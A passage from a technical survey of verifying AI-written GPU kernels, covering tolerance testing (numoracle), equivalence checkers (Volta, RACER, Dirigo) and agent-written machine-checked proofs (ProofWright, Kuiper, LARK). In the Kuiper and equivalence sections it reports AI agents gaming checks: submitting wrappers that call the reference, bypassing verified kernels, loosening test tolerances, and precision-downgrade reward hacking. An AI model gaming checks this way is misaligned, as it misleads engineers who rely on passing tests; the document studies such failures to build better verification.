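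Both kinds of bound depend on Σ|aᵢbᵢ|, the total size of the products ignoring their signs. The result can be much smaller than this total if positive and negative products cancel. Suppose 4,096 products have a total size of 4,096 but add up to 1. The worst-case error is then 0.00024 × 4,096, or about 1, which is 100% of the answer. If the products add up to 0.001 instead, the same error is about 1,000 times the answer. The relative error has no upper limit, so no value of rtol can cover every correct kernel on every input.

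Du and colleagues measured this effect on sums of 4,096 terms. When they mixed positive and negative inputs and scaled them up by a factor of about 300, a correct kernel failed KernelBench's test. The kernel passed with much larger inputs of a single sign, because the output grew along with the error.

### Setting tolerances from formats or past runs

Some developers have started to calculate tolerances instead of picking them. Engineers at AMD proposed a formula to replace a fixed atol of 100 in the company's tests of mixture-of-experts kernels, which serve models that send each token to only a few of their sub-networks. Shi gives it as

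rtol = f · max(u_c, u_o, K·u_acc)

atol = f · 2^⌊log₂ max|r|⌋ · max(u_c, 2u_o, K·u_acc)

Here u_c, u_o and u_acc are the unit roundoffs for the calculation, the output and the running total, K is the number of terms in each sum, and f is a safety factor. The power of two is the largest one that does not exceed the biggest reference value. For a bfloat16 kernel that adds 4,096 terms in float32 and has a largest output of 10, setting f = 1 gives an rtol of 0.0039 and an atol of 8 × 2 × 2^−8, or 0.0625. That is 1,600 times tighter than the old setting. But the only output value the formula uses is the largest, so it can't identify which elements lost accuracy through cancellation.

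Another method sets the tolerance from errors measured in correct kernels. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, recorded the largest error in each run of a correct kernel, took the 95th percentile of these errors and multiplied it by 1.5. For one float16 attention kernel, this cut the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. Across seven faulty kernels, the share of test cases that exposed the fault rose from 73.2% to 82.4%. False alarms also rose, from none to 20 in 1,882 cases with correct kernels.

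These tolerances fit the inputs that produced them and may not fit others. When Shi applied the same rule to three other libraries, it rejected 31% to 41% of later correct runs, and at least 90% of those on rows with a mean square close to ε. Those figures come from comparisons with PyTorch's less accurate reference, but switching to a float64 reference did not remove the problem.

### numoracle

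Shi's alternative is numoracle, a Python library that calculates a separate tolerance for every number in a kernel's output each time the test runs. It needs a reference program and a precision plan, which states where a kernel rounds and to which format. The plan covers stored results, running totals, conversions to 8-bit or 4-bit formats, and the accuracy of functions such as the exponential. It does not specify the order of additions, the division into tiles, or whether a multiplication and an addition share one rounding. Any kernel that follows the plan counts as correct. Rounding a total to 16 bits where the plan requires float32 would violate it.

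The check runs as follows.

1. An engineer writes the reference, much as in PyTorch, and marks the precision of each operation. For RMSNorm, the plan might square and add in float32, round the normalized row to bfloat16, multiply by the weights in float32 and store the result in bfloat16.
2. numoracle runs the reference in float64 on the same inputs as the kernel. With each value v, it stores an estimate of how far a correct kernel could be from v. Shi calls these pairs shadow values.
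3. Each rounding adds a possible error of about u·|v|, and later operations carry it forward. Tripling a value, for example, triples its possible error. Unrelated errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, while errors that come from the same rounding add up in full.
4. For each output, numoracle calculates the bound B = D + min(W, λR). D covers errors it does not treat as random, such as the inaccuracy of a math function. R is the combined scale of the random errors, and W is their worst-case total. The factor λ is √(2 ln(8N/δ)), where N is the number of outputs and δ is the chance of a false alarm that the engineer accepts. For a million outputs and a δ of one in a million, λ is about 7.7.
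5. The bound check requires |o − v| ≤ B for every output.
6. The rounding-interval check asks whether correct rounding could have produced the stored number.

An example from Shi shows why step 3 has to track where errors come from. Rounding 1 + 3/512 to bfloat16 increases it by 1/512. If a kernel multiplies 4,096 ones by the rounded number and adds the results, the same error enters 4,096 times and the total is off by exactly 8. A method that treated these as 4,096 independent errors would allow only 1.42 and reject a correct kernel every time. numoracle accounts for the shared source and allows 17.1.

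The rounding-interval check catches small errors that the bound allows. Suppose a kernel should store 1.9043 in bfloat16, and its value before storing is accurate to within 0.0001. The neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1.8984 and 1.9063, so correct rounding always gives 1.9063. A faulty kernel that truncates instead of rounding stores 1.8984. Its error of 0.0059 is within the bound of about 0.0075, but the interval check rejects it because correct rounding could not have produced that number.

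### Results and assumptions

Shi tested numoracle on 13 operations from Liger-Kernel, Unsloth (another library of training kernels) and vLLM, using two generations of NVIDIA GPU. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs on each GPU. Of those runs, 3,960 used the original correct kernels and 30,000 used versions rewritten to behave the same way, for example with different tile sizes. On the newer GPU, numoracle caught 116 of the 124 mutants that changed the output, while the four fixed rules caught between 59 and 83.

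| Test | Mutants caught (of 124) | Correct runs rejected on the main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 | 0% |
| AMD's formula with f = 1 | 83 | 18% |
| Each library's own tolerances | 77 | 8% |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 76 | 6% |
| PyTorch's defaults | 59 | 34% |

The fixed rules were at a disadvantage because they used a PyTorch reference in the same number format as the kernel. Shi therefore tuned 400 more sets of tolerances, some of them against a float64 reference. Of the sets that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of Liger inputs, none caught more than 31 of Liger's 53 mutants, while numoracle caught 50.

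Fixed tolerances can do as well as numoracle on familiar inputs. Shi chose one with full knowledge of the correct runs and the mutants, and it caught 52 of the 53 mutants without a false alarm. But it rejected 70% of correct runs on rows with a mean square close to ε. The main advantage of numoracle is that it adapts to inputs nobody tuned for.

The choice of mutants probably helped numoracle too, because about two-thirds of them change how a kernel rounds or which precision it uses, which is what numoracle models. Real bugs are a less tailored test, and numoracle detected eight of the nine that Shi replayed. It caught the vLLM offset bug in all 120 runs, while a tolerance of 0.01 caught it in 75. It also flagged the second vLLM fault in 83 of 90 runs and passed the corrected version every time.

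numoracle's guarantee against false alarms rests on four assumptions:

- **Rounding.** Each rounding error averages zero, given the errors before it.
- **Hardware.** Math functions and tensor cores are as accurate as the plan assumes.
- **Range.** No value overflows or leaves the domain of a function, as the square root of a negative number would.
- **Implementation.** numoracle's own float64 arithmetic is accurate enough.

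The weakest assumption is the one about rounding. A given input produces the same rounding errors every time, so δ is a probability within a mathematical model, not a failure rate that could be measured by repeating the run. A fixed-input mode drops the assumption and uses worst-case bounds instead. It caught the same number of Liger mutants but flagged somewhat fewer of their faulty runs.

Calibration can test the hardware assumption but can't prove it. Before using a new GPU, an engineer spends about a minute comparing its math functions with float64 and measuring how its tensor cores add. Shi found that the tensor cores' totals were biased towards zero on both GPUs, which fits earlier findings that they cut off digits instead of rounding. numoracle includes that error in D.

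When numoracle can't rule out an overflow, it reports the result as inconclusive. This happened in 3.7% of the runs with unusual inputs, all of which tested correct kernels or harmless rewrites.

A check takes roughly 80 times as long as the kernel, but that is only 5 to 14 milliseconds for Liger's kernels on the newer GPU. Writing the reference takes more effort. Most references need fewer than 30 lines, but Mamba2's took 145, including helper functions. A mistake in the plan can undermine the check. One of Shi's early plans caused false alarms because it listed a bfloat16 multiplication as float32.

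### Accuracy or agreement with existing code

The ninth bug, which numoracle missed, raises the question of what a kernel should match. Liger-Kernel's version of GEGLU, a step inside some language models, kept an intermediate result at higher precision than Hugging Face's version did. Many developers treat Hugging Face's model code as the standard. Liger's developers added the missing rounding step to make the two versions agree, even though the old kernel was more accurate.

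numoracle has a mode for each goal. In accuracy mode, the reference is the intended mathematics, and both versions of GEGLU pass. In parity mode, the reference includes chosen rounding steps from a trusted program, so a kernel has to reproduce them. Parity mode should have caught the old GEGLU kernel, but it did not. A tiny difference before the extra rounding step can push a value to either side of a rounding boundary, and the bound has to allow for both results. That made it too wide to separate the two versions.

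Making one program more accurate can do harm when its results have to match another's. In reinforcement learning, developers often generate a model's answers with serving code and update its weights with training code. *Training-Inference Parity in MoE Models* (2026) reports that fused serving kernels produce different results from the training code even when the two are mathematically equivalent, and that the differences compound from layer to layer. The article recommends keeping the two programs' log probabilities for tokens within 0.001 of each other, since a model can otherwise exploit the gap to raise its reward without getting better. For gradients, engineers can compare a kernel's error with the random noise already present in training.

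### Faults within the legal range

Some faults would escape even a perfect tolerance. If a test accepts every output that a correct kernel could produce, it must also accept a faulty kernel that produces one of those outputs. Shi states this as a limit on what any such test can reveal from a single run. Different inputs or more detailed outputs can get around this limit, but a tighter bound can't.

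For example, three of the eight mutants that numoracle missed had RMSNorm's ε in the wrong place. When a row's mean square is around 1, this changes the output by about one part in a million, far less than bfloat16 can represent. When the mean square is close to ε, the output changes by orders of magnitude, and numoracle caught every case. A proof of equivalence over the reals needs no tolerance and would expose the misplaced ε even without an input like that. Two other mutants changed the loss for individual rows, but the test compared only the average. Once the test compared the rows separately, numoracle caught both.

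Combining many runs should average away random errors and leave the consistent error caused by a fault, but correct kernels have consistent biases too. Unsloth's correct kernel for the gradient of rotary embeddings, which encode the positions of tokens, deviated from the float64 value in the same direction in every run. A test that pooled results across runs would eventually reject that kernel unless someone had first worked out how much bias to allow.

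## Automatic equivalence checking of kernels

An equivalence checker tries to prove automatically that a candidate kernel and its reference compute the same function over the real numbers for every input of one fixed shape. It runs each program on variables instead of numbers, a technique called symbolic execution. For example, a program that sets t = x + y and returns t × t has the symbolic output (x + y)². If a second program returns x² + 2xy + y², algebra shows that the two agree for all values of x and y.

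The first such tool for GPU kernels was Volta, by Driscoll and colleagues. It reads PTX, the low-level instruction language that NVIDIA's compiler produces before the final binary, so it doesn't matter which language the kernels were written in.

### Volta on four numbers

The worked example in the Volta paper compares the plain four-thread softmax kernel with the FlashAttention version, known as online softmax.

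1. **Expand the threads.** With the shape fixed, Volta can work out every loop and every memory address in advance. Each thread becomes, in effect, a straight list of instructions. In the plain kernel, thread 0 stores e^x₀ in slot 0, waits at the barrier, adds slots 0 to 3 and divides.
2. **Run them in one order.** Volta runs thread 0 until it reaches the barrier, then thread 1, and so on, and records every read and write of memory. Without the barrier, thread 0 would read slot 1 and thread 1 would later write to it, so Volta would report a data race.
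3. **Collect the formulas.** Each output is now a formula in x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃.
4. **Decide whether they are equal.** Volta subtracts one formula from the other and checks whether the difference is always zero.

The plain kernel's first output is

e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃)

Online softmax keeps a running maximum: M₁ = max(x₀, x₁), M₂ = max(M₁, x₂) and M₃ = max(M₂, x₃). Its first output is e^(x₀−M₃) / D, where

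D = ((e^(x₀−M₁) + e^(x₁−M₁)) · e^(M₁−M₂) + e^(x₂−M₂)) · e^(M₂−M₃) + e^(x₃−M₃)

Multiplying out the brackets turns the first term into e^(x₀−M₁) · e^(M₁−M₂) · e^(M₂−M₃), which equals e^(x₀−M₃). The other terms simplify in the same way, so D is the plain kernel's total multiplied by e^(−M₃). That factor also appears in the numerator and cancels.

### Why one order is enough

Volta tries only one of the many orders in which a GPU can run the threads. In the plain kernel, each thread has one instruction before the barrier and six after it, so four threads can interleave them in about 55 trillion ways.

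This works because most pairs of instructions from different threads can swap places without changing the result. The exceptions are conflicting accesses to the same memory. Either a barrier fixes their order, or they are a data race and Volta rejects the kernel. So when Volta finishes without finding a race, every other order would have produced the same formulas. Driscoll and colleagues call this property confluence, and they checked its proof in the proof assistant Agda, which verifies every step of a formal proof. They also proved that every race Volta reports can occur under some real order, so Volta raises no false alarms about races within the paper's model of a kernel.

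### Deciding whether two formulas are equal

Simplifying formulas by trial and error may never settle whether they are equal. Driscoll and colleagues proved that for one large class there is always an answer. The class consists of sums of the form

p₁·e^h₁ + p₂·e^h₂ + … + pₘ·e^hₘ

where every p and h is a polynomial in the inputs and no two h's differ only by a constant. Such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero.

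A case with one variable shows why. Suppose p₁·e^(2x) + p₂·e^x + p₃ is zero for every x, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are polynomials in x. Dividing by e^(2x) leaves p₁ plus two terms that approach zero as x grows. So p₁ must also approach zero, and the only polynomial that does so is zero. The same argument then shows that p₂ and p₃ are zero. Since different exponentials can't cancel each other, Volta only has to group the terms by exponent and check that each group's coefficients add to zero. It handles fractions by cross-multiplying.

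The theorem does not cover maxima, but Volta can simplify the patterns in which softmax uses them. The theorem also does not cover nested exponentials, which arise when one softmax feeds another. Volta tries to simplify these too, but it may fail to detect that two formulas are equal.

Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, did much worse than Volta on attention. An SMT solver is a program that decides automatically whether certain logical and arithmetic formulas can be true. Z3 failed on a single output of a FlashAttention kernel, even after Driscoll and colleagues added the rule that e^x · e^y = e^(x+y) and let it run for over five minutes. Volta needed about 6.4 seconds for the first output and typically 0.09 seconds for each one after that, because neighbouring outputs share much of their formula.

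### What Volta has verified

Driscoll and colleagues ran Volta on kernels written by people, AI models and a compiler.

| Kernels | Written by | Result | Time per kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 128 numbers, 7 versions | People (NVIDIA tutorial) | 4 equal, 3 with races | Under 0.01 s |
| Matrix multiplication, 7 versions | People (online tutorial) | All equal | 121–135 s |
| FlashAttention, 3 versions | People | All equal | 158–163 s |
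| Convolution | Language model | Equal | 46 s |
| Matrix multiplication, 3 versions | Claude Code | All equal | 42–53 s |
| Matrix multiplication, 3 tile sizes | TileLang compiler | All equal | 4–79 s |

The convolution is the most relevant to AI-written infrastructure because a language model optimized it, over 13 rounds, until it ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. The final version used tensor cores, cached indices and reordered memory accesses. Volta checked it without using any record of how the model had produced it.

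Driscoll and colleagues also found that some faulty memory reads go unnoticed on current hardware. In their example, 64 threads read from an array of 48 numbers in shared memory. The last 16 threads read past the end and get zeros, but never use them, so tests pass. NVIDIA's memory checker can miss this error, but Volta reports it. Volta also detected five known races in the scientific library OpenMM and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, and reported none after the developers fixed them.

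### Kernels outside Volta's reach

Volta accepts a kernel only under certain conditions, most of which it checks itself:

- **Fixed shapes.** The sizes of all arrays and the number of threads must be known in advance.
- **Fixed addresses and branches.** Input values may not decide which memory a thread uses or which instructions it runs. This excludes sorting and the top-k selection in mixture-of-experts models.
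- **Ordinary barriers.** Volta does not support asynchronous synchronization, in which some threads fetch data while others calculate.
- **Supported arithmetic.** It has no square root, which RMSNorm needs, and no trigonometric functions.
- **Matching blocks.** Each block of the candidate must do the same share of the work as the corresponding block of the reference.

The rule on branches can also help reveal hidden exceptions. The softmax kernel with a hidden exception for 1234.5 must test its first input for that value. If the compiler turns the test into a branch, Volta does not accept the kernel, which gives a reviewer a reason to read it.

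Volta assumes without checking that all blocks behave alike, and to save time it compares only block 0 of each kernel. But faults at the edges of an array usually affect the last block. For example, a kernel that launches three blocks for 1,000 numbers when it needs four still computes block 0 correctly, so the comparison would miss the mistake. KernelBench's tests often miss boundary faults too, so an engineer who relies on both checks could still deploy one.

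### Checking whole production kernels

*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes a checker that removes several of these limits. Like Volta, RACER executes PTX symbolically over the reals. But it runs every block, so the two programs can divide the work differently, and it supports programs that launch several kernels in a row. It also handles square roots, many atomic operations and some asynchronous copies.

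RACER first uses a computer algebra system to try to simplify the difference between two outputs to zero. If that fails, it substitutes specific numbers and computes the difference with exact fractions, or with guaranteed upper and lower bounds for functions such as the exponential. A nonzero difference proves that the programs are not equivalent. If neither step settles the question, RACER uses Z3 to search for an input on which the outputs differ. When two outputs have the same formula apart from variable names, RACER uses one proof for both. In one kernel, 16 proofs covered 8,192 outputs in 71 seconds, while checking each output separately exceeded a ten-minute limit.

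Vu and Tan applied RACER to 2,408 kernels from open-source libraries. The tool proved 1,698 of them equivalent to their references in at least one configuration without warnings, refused 499 and flagged 197 for review. Vu and Tan identified 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown, and maintainers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones.

Six of the 82 produce errors smaller than the tests' tolerances. One is in a normalization kernel that stores 1/√(variance + ε) and later recovers the variance from it. Squaring and inverting the stored number gives the variance plus ε, so the kernel should subtract ε. It adds ε instead, which makes the result too large by 2ε. If ε is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, the error is 0.002%. Tolerance-based tests have to accept errors that small, but comparing the formulas catches this one.

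Another bug shows up only at a single input value, which random tests would almost never draw. Hardshrink, an operation that sets small numbers to zero, should return 0 for an input equal to its threshold, but one library's kernel returned the input unchanged.

Volta detected only 9 of the 82 bugs, mostly because it could not run the kernels. This comparison favours RACER, since the set contains only bugs that Vu and Tan found with RACER. A RACER proof also depends on the reference being correct. Some references were independent implementations, but an AI agent drafted others. Some comparisons used the same kernel in a different configuration, so both versions could share a fault and still match.

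### Comparing a kernel with PyTorch code

Volta needs a kernel as its reference, but many engineers have only PyTorch code. *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) presents early work by the start-up Gimlet Labs on a tool that accepts programs in PyTorch or Triton, a Python-based language for writing kernels. The tool breaks both programs down into arithmetic on single numbers and uses Z3 to check whether any input makes their outputs differ.

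On KernelBench's single-operation tasks, the tool proved 16 optimized kernels equivalent and confirmed bugs in two that had passed numerical tests. It only handles kernels without loops. It checks Triton code before compilation is finished, so it would miss mistakes the compiler makes later, some of which a PTX checker could catch.

### One output, all inputs

Checking every output can take too long when there are millions. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) suggests checking only a few. The paper's tool, Dirigo, compares a single output for all inputs, whereas an ordinary test compares all the outputs for a single input.

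Equivalence checking can expose a bug that random tests miss, as in one AI-written kernel. The kernel should perform a convolution, take a minimum, add up a column of 64 numbers and apply GELU, a function that is almost flat for large negative inputs. One of its loops stops a step early, so it adds only half the column. With KernelBench's random inputs, the full and half sums are both so negative that GELU turns them into nearly the same number. In 400,000 sampled outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, one-twentieth of the tolerance. Because the bug is present at every output, checking any one of them for all inputs exposes it.

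Dirigo records the PyTorch operations and kernel launches in both programs, picks an output, and works backwards to the inputs that affect it. The solver Z3 then searches for input values that make the two programs produce different outputs. If Z3 finds any, Dirigo runs the original programs on them to confirm the difference.

Biberstein and colleagues tested 6,988 AI-written programs that had all passed KernelBench's check.

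| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Bug found | 600 |
| Correct at every output checked (at least 5) | 3,341 |
| Ran out of time | 1,175 |
| Not supported | 1,872 |

Dirigo found 97.3% of the bugs within two minutes. Of the 600 bugs, 374 were races, invalid memory accesses and similar violations that it found during symbolic execution, which doesn't depend on sampling outputs. It found the other 226 by comparing outputs.

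The method relies on the hypothesis that a bug revealed by few inputs will still affect many outputs. The 226 bugs seem to support it strongly. For 213 of them, every output that Biberstein and colleagues sampled was wrong, and checking just the first output exposed 218.

There are two reasons to discount these figures. Many programs in the dataset are near-copies of one another, and the 226 bugs come from at most 13 different tasks. More importantly, Dirigo found these bugs by sampling outputs, so it was more likely to miss bugs that affect only a few outputs. The rarest bug it found affected about 0.1% of outputs and took 1,289 checks to find.

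Better evidence comes from 1,646 programs for which Dirigo went on to check every output and found them all correct, so checking only a sample had missed no faults in those programs. Dirigo also reduces the risk of missing a fault by starting with outputs from the first and last threads of the first and last blocks, where boundary faults tend to be. But someone who wanted to hide a fault could confine it to one output in a million, and a quick check would probably miss it.

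Exhaustive checking is sometimes practical. Biberstein and colleagues estimated that it would take less than an hour on 40 processor threads for 58% of the programs in which they found no bug, and seven years for the slowest.

### Equal formulas, different numbers

All four tools treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, so a proof of equivalence does not rule out differences caused by rounding or overflow. Driscoll and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a strict floating-point checker would reject many good kernels just for adding numbers in a different order.

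Volta's own example has this problem. Plain softmax can overflow in float32 where online softmax does not, even when every score is below 88.7, the limit for a single exponential. For four scores of 88, each exponential is about 1.65 × 10^38, which float32 can represent, but their sum exceeds the format's limit of 3.4 × 10^38 and becomes infinity. Dividing by infinity gives 0, so the plain kernel returns four zeros instead of four values of 0.25, with no "not a number" value to reveal the error. If a coding agent replaced the online version with the plain one, Volta would approve the change.

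Volta also treats conversions between number formats as having no effect. If a kernel adds 4,096 ones from left to right in bfloat16, the sum stops increasing at 256, but the kernel has the same formula as a float32 kernel that returns 4,096. This kind of check therefore cannot detect precision downgrades, the most common exploit in NVIDIA's count of reward hacking.

Rounding can make even a reasonable kernel's output differ greatly from the reference. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) ran a textbook matrix multiplication on one of KernelBench's tasks, and its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5 through numerical error alone.

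Kernels that use approximations have the opposite problem. GELU has an exact definition and a popular approximation that takes less computation. For an input of 1, the exact version gives 0.84134 and the approximation gives 0.84119. Many engineers would accept either, but a strict checker rejects the swap because the two are different functions over the reals. It also rejects a kernel that replaces e^x with its own polynomial. NVIDIA's compiler routinely makes this kind of replacement for functions such as the logarithm, so RACER and Dirigo have to recognize the compiler's standard approximations and replace them with the exact function.

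Dirigo lets users declare the two versions of GELU equal, as Biberstein and colleagues did in their experiments. This avoids false alarms but doesn't limit the error. If a later step multiplies the output by 10,000, the gap of 0.00015 grows to 1.5, and the two versions still count as equal.

Whether an approximation is a bug depends on what the kernel is supposed to compute. One of the two bugs that Taneja and colleagues confirmed was a constant with too few digits, which caused an error about a hundredth the size of a typical tolerance. Equivalence checking can detect the changed constant, but somebody has to decide whether the change matters.

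Comparing formulas therefore works best alongside a numerical check such as numoracle. The comparison catches the misplaced ε that numoracle can miss, but it doesn't catch the normalization kernel with the inaccurate variance, because that kernel's formula is correct. A proof about the floating-point values could in principle cover both kinds of fault, but it usually takes far more work than an automatic tool can do on its own.

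## Machine-checked proofs written by AI agents

An equivalence checker can handle only the kinds of kernel its developers planned for. A proof assistant is more flexible because it only checks the steps of a proof written by someone else, so the proof can use any valid argument. But experts need a long time to write such proofs by hand. Since 2025, several research teams have had AI agents write them instead.

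### Who does what

The agent proposes a proof, and the proof assistant checks it against a small set of logical rules. If a step doesn't follow, the proof assistant reports it and the agent tries again. Nobody has to trust the agent, because an invented or careless argument fails the check.

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent proved that (x + |x|)/2 is the same function as ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The agent split the problem into two cases. If x is negative, |x| equals −x, so the sum is 0. Otherwise the sum is 2x, and half of that is x. The proof assistant Rocq accepted the argument. Because the proof covers every x, it rules out a hidden exception like the one in the softmax kernel.

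A checked proof still depends on several things that the proof assistant can't check:

- **The statement.** An agent may prove something weaker than what the engineer wanted.
- **The translation.** A proof assistant reasons about a mathematical description of the kernel, and that description has to match the real code.
- **The model of the chip.** Someone has to define what each instruction does and how threads interact.
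- **The tools.** These include the proof assistant itself and the compiler that produces the final binary.

Agents can also leave gaps in their proofs. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and F\* has a similar command called "admit". Projects therefore search finished proofs for these placeholders, and Lean can list every unproved assumption that a theorem depends on.

### ProofWright

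ProofWright was the first of these systems. It uses a program verifier called VerCors to verify kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's C++-based language for GPU code. VerCors relies on annotations, which are comments that state what must be true at a given point in the program.

VerCors controls memory access through permissions. Each memory location has a total permission of 1. A thread needs the full permission to write to the location, but any fraction is enough to read. While one thread can write, no other thread can read or write, which rules out data races. VerCors also checks that every access falls inside an array. The agent's annotations state which permissions each thread starts with and how barriers redistribute them. An SMT solver then tries to prove that the kernel never exceeds these permissions.

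Chatterjee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a kernel for each of the 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench Level 1. ProofWright verified that 74 of the kernels were free of data races and illegal memory accesses, taking about three minutes each on a laptop. The other 26 may also be free of these errors. In 17 cases the solver was unstable, meaning that small, irrelevant changes to the code could determine whether it found a proof. In the other nine, the agent couldn't work out the permissions or VerCors didn't support the code. Much of the success came from a guide that the agent compiled from kernels it had already verified. Without the guide, using only documentation and ten worked examples, it verified 13 kernels.

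Each result holds only under the conditions in the annotations, such as a block size of 256. A sigmoid kernel written by GPT-4.1 shows why they matter. The kernel processes numbers in groups of four, and then the first thread of each block handles up to three leftovers. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that several blocks can write to the same leftover position. But in the code they print, this happens only if a block has one or two threads, because with larger blocks every block after the first starts past the end of the array. Engineers rarely launch blocks that small, which may be why NVIDIA's race detector found nothing. A verifier has to either reject the kernel or add a minimum block size to the conditions.

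Proving that kernels compute the right function was much harder. A fixed program translated the PyTorch reference into Rocq. The agent wrote a Rocq version of the kernel, proved the two versions equal over the integers or real numbers, and restated the result as a VerCors annotation. VerCors then checked the CUDA code against that annotation. The method worked for 14 kernels, all elementwise, with each thread computing one output. For three loss functions, it verified the first of two kernels but not the second, which added up the results.

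No tool checks that the agent's annotations restate the Rocq definitions correctly, so the team compared them by hand. In one example printed in the paper, the Rocq proof is about (x + |x|)/2, but the annotation and the kernel both omit the parentheses and compute x + |x|/2. For an input of 2, that gives 3 instead of 2. VerCors would accept this kernel because it matches its annotation. The missing parentheses may be only a misprint, but a real kernel with the same mistake could also pass.

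### Kuiper

A kernel written in a language designed for proofs does not have to be translated into logic. Kuiper, which Vedadi Gargary and colleagues also draw on, is such a language, built inside the proof assistant F\*. An agent writes the kernel, its specification and its proof together. Once F\* accepts them, another program converts the kernel to CUDA. Kuiper's type system rules out memory errors and data races, and the specification defines what the kernel must compute. One proof can cover many shapes, number formats and tile sizes, whereas Volta needs a new check for each shape.

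Martínez and Sorensen argue for machine-checked proofs by citing three faulty softmax kernels that passed KernelBench's test. One lacked a barrier and had a data race, one skipped half the outputs, and one stored every value one place too far right. All three kernels' errors stayed within the test's tolerance (0.0001 in the version they tested), and on this task even an all-zero output would pass. An audit that combined code review with deliberate mutations found the faults, without using Kuiper. But Kuiper's types would rule out the race, and nobody could prove that either of the other two kernels computes softmax.

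Working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, they then produced verified Kuiper kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks. For simple operations such as ReLU, the specification fixes the exact floating-point result. The paper's text counts 14 tasks of this kind, although its appendix marks 22. The other specifications use an approximation relation, written ≈, between a floating-point number and a real one. For the mean squared error of two lists, the specification is roughly

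if p ≈ P and t ≈ T, then result ≈ MSE(P, T)

where p and t are the stored lists, P and T are their ideal real values, and MSE is the exact mathematical function. The relation ignores rounding, so a computed sum approximates the real sum of whatever its inputs approximate. A proof built from such steps shows that the kernel follows a correct formula.

The ≈ specification for matrix multiplication puts no limit on the error. The textbook version meets it despite differing from PyTorch by up to 53.5. A version with Kahan summation, which corrects for the rounding error of each addition, also meets it and differs from PyTorch by only about 0.03. An engineer would still need a numerical test to tell the two apart.

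The 100 solutions also took considerable human effort. One author planned the work, reviewed every kernel and helped when agents got stuck. Early on, the agents submitted wrappers that called the PyTorch reference, CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel, and test scripts with loosened tolerances. A few technical lemmas about which parts of the GPU can access a resource are still unproven. The guarantee also depends on F\*, its SMT solver, the conversion to CUDA, and small unverified CPU programs that launch the kernels. Most of the kernels are slower than hand-tuned code, and an engineer with a fast CUDA kernel must rewrite it to verify it with Kuiper.

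### LARK's model of a GPU

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that verifies existing low-level kernels against PyTorch references. It accepts kernels written in PTX, CUDA or HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA). Its developers wanted everything that people have to trust to be settled before the system receives a kernel.

The team started with a machine model in Lean. A state of the machine records every register, the contents of each kind of memory, and each thread's position in the program. The model defines how each instruction changes that state. Numbers in the model are exact, and an operation with no defined result, such as reading memory that nobody has written, counts as a fault. To check the definitions, the team ran each instruction on a real GPU with random operands and compared the results with the model's. The comparison showed that they had defined an instruction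 for 2^x as e^x.

A fixed program, not an agent, translates each kernel into a list of instructions in Lean. It then converts the list back into text, which has to match the original kernel byte for byte. People therefore need to trust only the code that converts the list back into text. For PTX, that code is 320 lines long, compared with 1,405 for the code that reads the kernel.

The theorem that LARK tries to prove is

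for every x and σ: if In(σ, x), then K(σ) is defined and Out(K(σ)) = S(x)

Here x is the input and σ is a starting state of the machine. In(σ, x) means σ holds x in the right places and has the right number of threads. K(σ) is the state after the kernel runs. It is defined only if the kernel always finishes without a fault and in the same final state. Out reads the result from the output array, and S is the PyTorch reference. The shapes of the arrays are fixed.

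The theorem must hold for every starting state, which rules out kernels that depend on leftover data. If a kernel gave the right answer only when a certain memory slot already held 0, the theorem would be false, because that slot holds another number in some starting states. Agents can't weaken the theorem, because LARK generates it from the task's list of arguments. However, an agent may help write the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, which the team tests on random inputs but does not prove correct.

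### LARK's three obligations

LARK splits the theorem into three parts, called obligations. The paper illustrates them with a PTX kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies two float16 matrices. Each output is a dot product of 256 pairs of numbers. In each of 16 steps, the kernel copies a slab of each matrix into shared memory and multiplies the slabs, which covers 16 of the pairs.

1. **Race freedom.** Between one barrier and the next, no thread may write to a location that another thread reads or writes. If W and R are the sets of locations that a thread writes and reads, then for any two threads j and k, both Wⱼ ∩ Wₖ and Wⱼ ∩ Rₖ must be empty. The same rule applies to warps and blocks. In the example, removing one barrier would let a thread load the next slab while another was still reading the current one. A fixed program writes most of these proofs, and an agent takes over when the program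 can't work out the addresses.
2. **Segmentation.** The translated kernel is a long list of instructions that jumps from place to place, which makes it hard to reason about. An agent reorganizes it into segments with ordinary loops and proves that both versions always produce the same state. In the example, twelve steps become one segment that runs four times, inside a loop that runs 16 times.
3. **Equivalence.** An agent proves that the segmented version computes the PyTorch function. For the matrix kernel, it can show that after n rounds each running total is the sum of the first 16n products. If that holds after one round, it also holds after the next, which adds 16 more products. After 16 rounds, each total includes all 256.

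Race freedom has to be established first because LARK, like Volta, runs the threads in a single order, which is enough only if there are no races. LARK relies on earlier research for the result that one order is enough when there are no races, and does not prove it in Lean, whereas Driscoll and colleagues checked their own proof of it in Agda.

Segmentation saves tokens on complicated kernels. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 still verified a FlashAttention kernel but used 29% more input tokens. On two shorter kernels, the model used fewer tokens without segmentation.

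### What LARK has verified

The main tests used KernelCraft, a benchmark with 12 single operations at Level 1 and a set of fused operations at Level 2. For each task and language, every agent had to verify the same kernel without changing it. The last group in the table comes from open-source projects such as the serving frameworks vLLM and SGLang.

| Kernels | Agent's model | Certified | Mean input tokens per certified kernel |
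|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, PTX | GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 315 million |
| Level 1, CUDA | GLM 5.3 | 9 of 12 | 280 million |
| Level 1, HIP | GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 312 million |
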